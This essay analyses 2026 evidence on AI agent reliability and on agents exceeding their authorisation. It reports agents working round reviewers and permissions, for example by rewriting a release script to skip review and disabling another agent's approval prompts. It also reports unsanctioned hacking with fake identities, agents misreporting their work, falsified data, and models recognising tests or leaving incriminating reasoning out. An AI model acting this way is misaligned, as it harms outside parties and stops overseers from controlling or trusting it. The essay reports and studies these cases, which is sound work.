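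A rough check against OpenAI's published rates suggests that Naam's figure of 16 minutes is about the right size. If the rates of 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks are joined by a logistic curve, the shape METR uses, the curve reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, before any adjustment. The close match is partly luck, because changing the 35% by one point moves the result to 13 or 20 minutes.

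Ambiguous and impossible requests cannot explain much of the gap. If one request in ten had been impossible to complete, the agents' success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the curve would reach 80% at about 26 minutes, still far short of nine hours.

Experts' speed explains more of the gap. METR times people who are new to the code, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A nine-hour METR task might then take an OpenAI researcher less than an hour. A full tenfold correction would shrink the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. But this assumes that OpenAI estimated how long its own experienced staff would take. If it estimated the time for an ordinary engineer, the correction should be smaller.

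The benchmark figure is also partly an extrapolation. Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tests as four hours, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. A tenfold correction for expertise would nearly close that gap. However, the comparison understates the gap, because Mythos Preview dates from early 2026 and OpenAI's staff were using newer models by October.

The choice of tasks could make the real-work figure too high or too low. People tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, so success across all of a researcher's work would probably be lower. But a researcher may also delegate a 15-minute bug because she has already failed to find it, which makes the task unusually hard for its length.

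The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. The same curve through OpenAI's two rates reaches 50% at about 2 hours 13 minutes. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about five times as long, so faster experts could account for the whole difference. Newer models would widen the gap somewhat. At 80%, the gap is too large for faster experts to easily explain, which suggests that agents at OpenAI fail on many short tasks that would look easy on a benchmark.

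One likely reason is that 16 minutes is an average over very different kinds of work. Agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks, so the 80% horizon for monitoring may be far longer. For serving code, where they succeed a quarter of the time, it may be much shorter, and perhaps they don't reach 80% on tasks of any length. A manager deciding what to stop checking would learn more from separate horizons for the two jobs than from a single figure for the company.

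### Whether the gap is closing

If agents were worse at real work by a constant factor, progress on benchmarks would still predict progress at real work, with a delay. For a 33-fold gap, the delay would be about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts that in under a decade agents will be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if the measured horizons are wrong by a factor of ten.

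Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that from June to October the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. OpenAI's rates for March and October point the same way when a logistic curve is fitted to each month:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min |

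At the pace of METR's recent results, the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time should both have more than tripled in seven months. The 50% length came close, growing 2.6-fold, or doubling about every five months, but the 80% length barely changed. METR expects task lengths at different success rates to grow at similar speeds, but these figures suggest that agents at OpenAI took on longer jobs without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

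The evidence for that is thin. Changing the March rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks by one percentage point can put that month's 80% length anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes, so the true figure could have doubled by October or not grown at all. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. Naam uses data from more months and task lengths, but he relies on the same classifier, and his data reflect the same choices about what to delegate.

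He also overstates his case when he calls the benchmark charts "wrong". METR's results can be accurate for well-specified tasks, measured by how long they take skilled newcomers. But a nine-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do nine hours of an OpenAI researcher's work without anyone needing to check it.

### Faster research with people still in it

A METR study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, seems at first to contradict Naam. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's extensive use of AI in research. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had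 been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance rather than "fully autonomous contributions", though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The speed-up could therefore have occurred even with low rates of unaided success. A researcher whose agent fails at half its tasks can still work much faster if she notices the failures quickly and the agent is cheap to rerun. The study also measures progress by benchmark scores, so it shows faster improvement on the kind of task where tests and real work differ most.

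Anthropic gave METR unusually good access: internal benchmark results, surveys, records of code and spending, documents on autonomous research contributions and about 15 interviews with key staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose what access it had and whether a conclusion depended on redacted material, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI.

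Google reached a different conclusion about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but adds that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. The two companies may differ, or they may be measuring different things, since agents can speed up several steps of a project without making the whole project much shorter. The two accounts agree on supervision, since people are still part of the process at both companies.

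Autonomous work may not stay a minor part of Anthropic's research. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from the company's internal data that its model Claude will lead its research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Supervisors could still oversee research that Claude leads, but they would have more to check than when an agent carries out a single step.

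### Work without an answer key

There is much less evidence from outside the companies' own research. 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes some attempts to gather it, including simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" in which agents organise live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments include the messiness that benchmarks leave out, but a single café isn't enough to calculate a success rate. The episode ranks the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting when AI will match people in all areas.

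Even if a program could test every step of a research project, the project could pass every test and still produce a poor result. An agent might write code that runs correctly for an experiment that doesn't answer the research question, and a specialist would reject the paper.

Mathematics offers enough cases to calculate a success rate. In Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, one component proposes a solution, a second looks for errors and a third revises, repeating until the second accepts the answer or the attempts run out. Aletheia was 95.1% accurate on 30 difficult Olympiad-level problems, up from 65.7% for its predecessor in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't and mostly gets everything*. When Google DeepMind ran it in December 2025 on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as unsolved,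 only 6.5% of its answers were useful.

The Erdős problems were bound to be harder because mathematicians had already failed to solve them, so the drop from 95.1% to 6.5% doesn't measure how much performance carries over from tests to work. Research also requires knowledge of the literature, which Olympiad problems do not. Once Aletheia could search the web, it invented far fewer sources, but it sometimes misrepresented what real papers contained. Readers can catch an invented title with one search, but they have to open the paper to catch a misreported theorem.

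Aletheia produced some real results, including all the mathematics in one arithmetic geometry paper, but finding them took people who could tell useful answers from useless ones. When 6.5% of answers are useful, a mathematician has to read about 15 to find one worth keeping, even after the system has checked its own work.

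## Do newer models behave more consistently and predictably?

A mathematician who knew in advance which 6.5% of Aletheia's answers were useful could skip the rest, but she can't identify them from an average success rate. She would be better off with an agent that fails on the same tasks every time, or one that reports low confidence when it is wrong.

### Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time

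Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and each succeeds 80% of the time. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, while the erratic agent solves each task four times in five. A supervisor who knows which tasks the steady agent fails can stop checking most of its work, but still has to check everything the erratic agent does. The average success rate doesn't distinguish the two agents, and neither does an 80% time horizon.

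Outcome consistency expresses the difference as a number. For each task, *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run turns out the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. The steady agent scores 1 because its success rate on each task, *p*, is always 1 or 0. The erratic agent, whose *p* is 0.8 on every task, scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The chance that all five runs of a task succeed averages 80% for the steady agent and 0.8⁵, or about 33%, for the erratic one.

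The erratic agent's one advantage is that rerunning it can correct its mistakes. If its mistakes on different runs are independent, the majority answer from five runs will be right 94% of the time, whereas rerunning the steady agent gains nothing. This works for questions with answers that are easy to compare, but not for refunds, because the first run has already moved the money.

The formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success, so an agent that never solves anything also scores 1. Very high accuracy also guarantees a fairly high score. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time scores at least 0.81, no matter how its failures are distributed. Outcome consistency can therefore rise only because accuracy has risen.

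### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

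Their twelve metrics fall into four groups:

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | They ran each task several times and compared the runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | They compared success rates with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a Brier score that combines them | They asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 |
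| Safety | Rule compliance, severity of violations | They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the log of each run |

For the reworded instructions, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried person, with typos and abbreviations but all the information intact. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. They also changed details of the environment, so that a flight time might appear as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00.

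Wherever they could, the researchers set the temperature to zero, which minimizes the randomness in how a model picks its next word. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding differences when a server is busy. Some of these agents might be less consistent in ordinary use because developers often choose a higher temperature.

An earlier preprint of the study contained an error that made agents look less consistent than they were. Its formula gave a score of zero to every task where the runs did not all succeed or all fail, so four successes in five scored no higher than an even split. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, explains the correction. The team also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA questions from a file on the test machine or from online copies of the benchmark, and that many had gone straight to the online copies. The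 team blocked access to both before producing the current scores.

### More tasks solved, nearly as many mixed results

Of three models tested on τ-bench, the newer ones succeeded much more often but were only slightly more consistent. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, succeeded in 79.5% of runs and had an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2, released four months earlier, succeeded in 60.3% of runs and scored 0.79 for consistency in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The oldest model in the study, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, succeeded in about 20% of runs and scored 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*.

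Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but these τ-bench figures fit three. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks, three runs each), while no whole number of successes in 130 runs rounds to 79.5%. With three runs per task, the scores can be converted back into counts of tasks:

| Model | Solved in every run | Mixed results | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
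| GPT-5.2 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The newer models solved many more tasks on every attempt, but the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. A supervisor who upgraded from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 would have fewer tasks to send to a colleague, but almost as many on which one success is weak evidence that the model will succeed again.

The same counts also suggest that the newer model was somewhat more dependable on tasks it could solve. Of the tasks that GPT-5.2 solved at least once, it solved about two-thirds every time. For GPT-5.5, the share was nearly four-fifths. Outcome consistency reflects little of this improvement because it also credits the older models for tasks they always failed.

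The sample is small, however, so a difference of one or two tasks could be chance. Three runs are also too few to show that an agent can be left alone with a task, because an agent that succeeds four times in five will pass all three about half the time.

The lack of progress is clearer on GAIA, which has over six times as many tasks. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy nearly doubled from 33.2% to 62.8%, but outcome consistency only rose from 0.58 to 0.60, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. If someone gave GPT-5.5 the same question twice, one run would succeed and the other would fail roughly 25% to 30% of the time, compared with about 13% on τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku had a much higher consistency score on GAIA (0.84), but mainly because it nearly always failed.

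Agents also vary in how they reach an answer. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using a similar mix of actions on each run but 0.53 for taking them in a similar order. Its use of resources, such as time and money, typically varied between runs by about half the average. Someone auditing logs therefore can't learn one normal path and look for departures from it.

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. If that is right, making models bigger won't by itself make them more consistent.

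### Confidence scores that are right on average

A supervisor can cope with an erratic agent if its stated confidence is informative. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the agent is right, and discrimination is how well it separates successes from failures. Suppose an agent produces 100 tax fixes, 20 of them wrong. If it reports 80% confidence in every fix, it is perfectly calibrated, but the supervisor still has to check all 100 to find the errors. If it reports 99% confidence in the correct fixes and 95% in the wrong ones, it is overconfident, but she can find all 20 errors by checking only the fixes marked 95%.

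Princeton's calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate. Its discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so assigning confidence at random would score 0.5.

| Model | Calibration, GAIA | Calibration, τ-bench | Discrimination, GAIA | Discrimination, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
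| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Calibration improved greatly on both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained newer models to be less overconfident, though they can't confirm it.

On τ-bench, higher accuracy alone could explain the improvement in calibration. The researchers found that all the agents were overconfident there, so an agent's average confidence should be roughly its success rate plus its calibration gap. That gives between 87% and 91% for all three models in the table. Average confidence thus seems to have stayed about the same while the success rate rose from 20% to 80%. If GPT-5.5's confidence stayed near 90% on harder tasks, its calibration would be much worse.

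The GAIA results suggest a real change in the confidence agents report, with GPT-5.2 expressing more doubt than Claude 3 Haiku on questions it often got wrong. GPT-5.2 was right 33% of the time, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 19 percentage points, so its average confidence was at most 52%. Claude 3 Haiku was right 13% of the time, and its average confidence was about 75% if it was overconfident throughout.

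The trend in discrimination differs between benchmarks. It rose on τ-bench, where Claude 3 Haiku had tended to be more confident in its failures than in its successes. But GPT-5.5 failed only 16 of its 78 runs, so its discrimination score of 0.72 is based on few failures. Rabanser and colleagues also checked whether keeping only an agent's most confident results would raise its accuracy on τ-bench. This worked better than random selection only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and the improvement was modest.

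On GAIA, discrimination hardly improved, and in some of the newest models it got worse. The most accurate model succeeded in 79.2% of runs but had a discrimination of only 0.57. Its supervisor would know that about a fifth of its answers were wrong but have almost no indication of which ones. The difference between benchmarks may arise because a τ-bench agent can often tell from the simulated customer's replies that something has gone wrong, while a GAIA agent that relies on a misleading web page may get no such sign.

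### Fewer broken rules and less trouble with rewording

Rule compliance improved more than anything else. The τ-bench rules require an agent to verify the customer's identity, charge and refund the correct amounts, change only what the customer asked for and resist pressure to make exceptions. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

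The remaining violations were only slightly less severe. On a scale where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, the average severity was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5, so at least one of GPT-5.5's violations counted as high. Expected harm per task therefore fell mainly because newer models broke rules much less often.

Rewording hurt GPT-5.5 less than GPT-5.2. When the researchers rephrased the questions on GAIA, GPT-5.2 lost 27% of its successes and GPT-5.5 lost 9%. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 lost 13% and GPT-5.5 lost none. A slight misreading may do no harm on τ-bench because the agent has only a limited set of actions, while a GAIA agent that reads a question differently may search for the wrong thing from the start. Rewording hurt most models more than broken tools did. Sensitivity to wording matters when several people use the same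 agent, because a task that works for the person who tested it may fail for a colleague who phrases it differently.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Princeton's overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It is 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.76 for GPT-5.2 and 0.84 for GPT-5.5. Their average accuracy on the two benchmarks is 17%, 47% and 71%, respectively. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

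Comparing these numbers directly makes the lag look larger than it is. Most models already scored close to 1 for coping with faults and changed formats, which leaves the overall score little room to rise. It makes more sense to compare the gap between each score and a perfect one. GPT-5.5 closed a third of GPT-5.2's gap in reliability and 46% of its gap in accuracy. Reliability still improved more slowly, and on GAIA nearly all of the gain came from robustness. Princeton considers GPT-5.5 no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessors, which include a version of GPT-5.2 with more reasoning.

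Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency and predictability need separate measurement because current models are far from perfectly accurate. They accept that a model that is always right would also be perfectly consistent and could safely claim complete confidence. As models improve, researchers also design harder benchmarks, so there will probably always be tests on which models often fail.

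The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, because at 99% accuracy outcome consistency can't fall below 0.96 and measuring it adds little. But people tend to give better models harder work, which lowers accuracy again.

The study covers two benchmarks and uses one scaffold for each, so the same model might behave quite differently inside a product such as Claude Code or Codex. The compliance results depend on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly recognising violations by much newer models. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so there are no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

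The scores also don't show whether a new model still succeeds where the old one did. In *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, the data company Toloka reports running GPT-5.5 and several versions of GPT-5.6 on the same 711 business workflows. Every version of GPT-5.6 scored lower than the matching GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 reliably failed some workflows that GPT-5.5 had reliably completed. Two-thirds of those failures came from a wrong value or from unnecessary actions, such as creating duplicate records. The workflows are private and Toloka has a commercial interest in evaluation, so this is weak evidence about GPT-5.6 in general. Still, it illustrates why a list of tasks that an agent always gets right may no longer be accurate after an upgrade.

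### Less checking as the work goes on

Benchmarks usually test tasks separately, but an agent at work may go through a long queue of them. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed agents through such a queue, as epidemiologists follow a group of people over time. They gave 106 agents, built on nine models, the same 20 data-analysis tasks and recorded whether each agent looked at the data before deciding how to analyse it, for example by checking that everyone's body mass index was in valid units.

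The agents checked the data on 83% of the first ten tasks but only 68% of the last ten. Even so, the share of wrong or missing answers fell slightly, from 31% to 29%. The agents may have learned which checks they could skip, or the later tasks may have been easier.

Checking seems to help a little. Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next one wrong. If checking was the cause, about 7% fewer answers would have been wrong or missing if every agent had checked as often as the most careful quarter (95% confidence interval 0% to 14%). Agents' growing familiarity with the work could hide an effect this small. Supervisors may find it more useful to know that an agent's first few jobs make it look more careful than it will be later.

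A second group of 200 agents opened unnecessary files in their task folder on 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the other twelve. But they went beyond the folder, for instance by searching the rest of the system, on 17% to 19% of tasks throughout, so waiting for them to complete more tasks would not have solved that problem.

Jiang and Colditz also found that when two agents built on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. That lies between GPT-5.5's rates on τ-bench and GAIA, although the tasks and most of the conditions differed. The study wasn't designed to rank models, so it doesn't show whether newer ones are more consistent.

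### Reliable programs from unreliable agents

An agent that behaves differently on each run can still produce dependable work if something catches its mistakes. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten standard Linux programs, including the search tool grep. The agents worked from the programs' manuals, without access to the existing code. They turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, planned the program, then wrote it one checklist item at a time. They kept revising the code until it passed every test. Where a manual was unclear, the human operator decided what the program should do.

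The researchers then fuzz tested the new programs and the latest human-written versions, feeding them large amounts of random or altered input to see whether they crashed or hung. The agents' versions were typically as reliable as the human-written ones and often more so.

This result is compatible with the Princeton findings because it measures the finished program, after many rounds of testing and correction. The shop's tax fix would benefit from the same process if its tests covered enough kinds of order. But fuzz testing catches only crashes and hangs, so a version of grep that returned the wrong lines could pass. The model may also have learned from the original programs in training, although Shafique and colleagues noticed no similarities in the code.

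They also stress that the quality depended heavily on the instructions and on how the human operator responded. Other research using different methods has found much worse results. One study they cite tested agents on adding features to existing software, and the best agent produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time.

The agents' programs also failed in different ways. They had fewer memory errors, such as writing data outside the space reserved for it, but more hangs, such as loops that never end. A reviewer used to looking for memory errors in human code would need to pay more attention to whether each loop can finish.

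## Do agents stay within what they were authorised to do?

An agent can finish a task correctly and still do something its user never allowed. Suppose the online shop accepts new code only after a review. The agent fixes the tax bug, finds that it can't release the fix without a review, and edits the release script so that the fix can skip it. Customers now pay the right tax, so a test of the tax calculation passes. But the shop has lost its review step, possibly without knowing it.

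A rising success rate can hide this kind of overstepping, and greater capability can make it more damaging. Suppose an older agent oversteps in one task in 1,000 and is too limited to do more than $1,000 of damage each time. The expected damage is then at most $1 per task. If a more capable replacement oversteps half as often but does $50,000 of damage each time, the expected damage rises to $25 per task, even though the new agent probably fixes more bugs.

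Newer models broke far fewer rules in Princeton's τ-bench runs, but the agents in its airline tests had only a fixed set of booking tools. The agents in the main incidents of 2026 could reach real organisations over the internet.

### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been working on very hard problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's next major model. The incident led OpenAI to test whether agents with separate tasks try to contact one another. On similar problems, GPT-5.6 Sol considered the possibility of contact in 43% of a sample of runs and GPT-6 Astra in under 4%.

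OpenAI now also automatically monitors everything its Astra models do with tools inside the company and alerts staff who can stop a run. Each model must pass conduct tests before employees can use it widely. OpenAI paused any work that did not yet meet these rules.

Anthropic reported incidents similar to OpenAI's. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), test versions of both companies' models accessed other organisations' online platforms, and both companies later said it would make sense to pace development.

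The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident in July and published enough detail to calculate a rate. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of those runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

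These rates are a poor way to compare the models because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day, and that models had sometimes compromised outside systems.

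The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI stopped every run within an hour. It now requires a justification before giving agents internet access in a test and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

### What the test conditions leave out

The 8% figure is very weak evidence of how often an agent would attack a stranger's project while fixing a tax bug. AISI had asked the agents to hack something, given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Ordinary users don't get that combination. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

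The faulty prompts don't fully explain what happened, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told these agents to deceive anyone. AISI also hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it didn't think models trained to behave well would need that instruction. Most real instructions leave just as much unsaid. For example, a developer who asks an agent for a tax fix doesn't usually tell it not to impersonate her colleagues.

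### The same tests on two model generations

OpenAI's system card compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Both models were given the same tests, most of them without the released product's safeguards.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an automated reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
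| Attacking an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Harmful side effects in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misconduct in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better on every test. OpenAI built the first two after Astra finished training, so the model could not have been trained on them. Both begin just after the agent meets a barrier, so the 19% is the share of such encounters in which Astra pressed on. The share of all tasks in which it did so would be much lower.

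The office tests are designed with vague instructions and confusing permissions, and they count outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Users get the written rules by default, so the improvement relevant to them is from Sol's 8.0% to Astra's 3.0%, which is smaller than the drop from 18.8% to 3.4% without the rules. The rules cut Sol's rate by more than half but barely changed Astra's. Astra may already ask in most of the situations the rules cover, in which case its remaining violations would mainly be ones that written rules don't prevent.

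The test in the last row is the closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex and had each model redo the final stretch of work with simulated tools. A monitoring model then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 flags at that level, about one per 740 tasks, and Astra received 34, about one per 1,600. If the two models were equally careful, chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand comparisons. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

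Some of the 34 cases would matter a great deal to a supervisor. In one, a user asked for emergency changes to go live from an unreviewed copy of the code. The system blocked this, so Astra rewrote the release script to allow it. In another, a user wanted Astra to set up another agent that would run every hour, repair failing code and merge the result. Astra gave that agent every available permission and turned off the setting that made it ask before each action, which removed supervision from its future work.

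The fall in flags may overstate the improvement, because the monitoring model may have missed more of Astra's violations than of Sol's. It relied on the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, although flags fell in most other categories.

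### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

The improvement did not continue with the next upgrade. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

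GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead, on 17 November. OpenAI's summary of its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most conduct tests, particularly those of agents' work. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what it had done. OpenAI thus seems to have restored the earlier standard on scope without fully fixing the reporting problem.

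Overstepping is harder to catch when an agent reports its work poorly. Suppose the agent can't run half the shop's tests because a password has expired, and it reports the tax fix as finished without mentioning the tests it didn't run. A developer who reads only the report has no reason to look further.

### A test on which the newer model did worse

AISI built a simulation based on the summer's incidents and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before release. The agent faces a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate the internet, so no real systems are at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, with its cyber filters off, Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra's attacks included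 creating fake identities, as the Mythos 5 agent had done in July.

The same two models rank in the opposite order on OpenAI's test with the off-limits service, although it also uses very hard hacking tasks. One possible reason is that OpenAI planted its service inside the testing setup, while AISI's simulated targets were external software projects. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training, and Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without applying the same restraint to external targets. Ability could also contribute, because an attack on a software project takes many steps and a weaker agent may try one without getting far enough to count.

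Astra attacked outside targets far less often when its instructions were more explicit about internet access. According to AISI's results in the system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Setting a clear limit is therefore one of the easiest precautions to take, though agents still broke it in one run in 250. In its guide for GPT-6.2, OpenAI similarly advises developers to spell out which decisions need the user's input and to have the model check in before doing anything irreversible, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*.

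Asking for permission helps only if the agent waits for an answer. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, Astra had noted in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which weakens all of these results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in its written reasoning across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 28% of samples at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence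 either way about how Astra behaves.

Models are less likely to recognise a test when the tasks are realistic. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some of the better evidence that the improvement is real, but it excludes only the suspicions that the models put into words. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, so the problem has grown since.

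A model may behave unusually well when it thinks its restraint is being graded. It may also behave worse than it would in real use, because it may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone if it thinks they are simulated. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the attacks would be weak evidence of how it would behave on real systems.

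But a model can also be wrong about whether its environment is real. In earlier incidents, models from other developers claimed that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their scope. AISI could not establish when the agents in its own July runs knew they were dealing with real people, though the effect on the open-source maintainer was the same either way.

### Fewer violations or worse ones

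Developers and critics draw different conclusions from this record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites the halving of serious flags as evidence that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow with each generation, and so regards unchanged scores as a step backwards.

Tests of what these models can do support the critics' concern about severity. AISI built a simulated company network without deliberately including a way in, and tested three of OpenAI's models on it with their safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models had been told to break in, so the test measured only their skill. But an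 agent that oversteps today could get into networks that OpenAI's best model could not break into a few months earlier.

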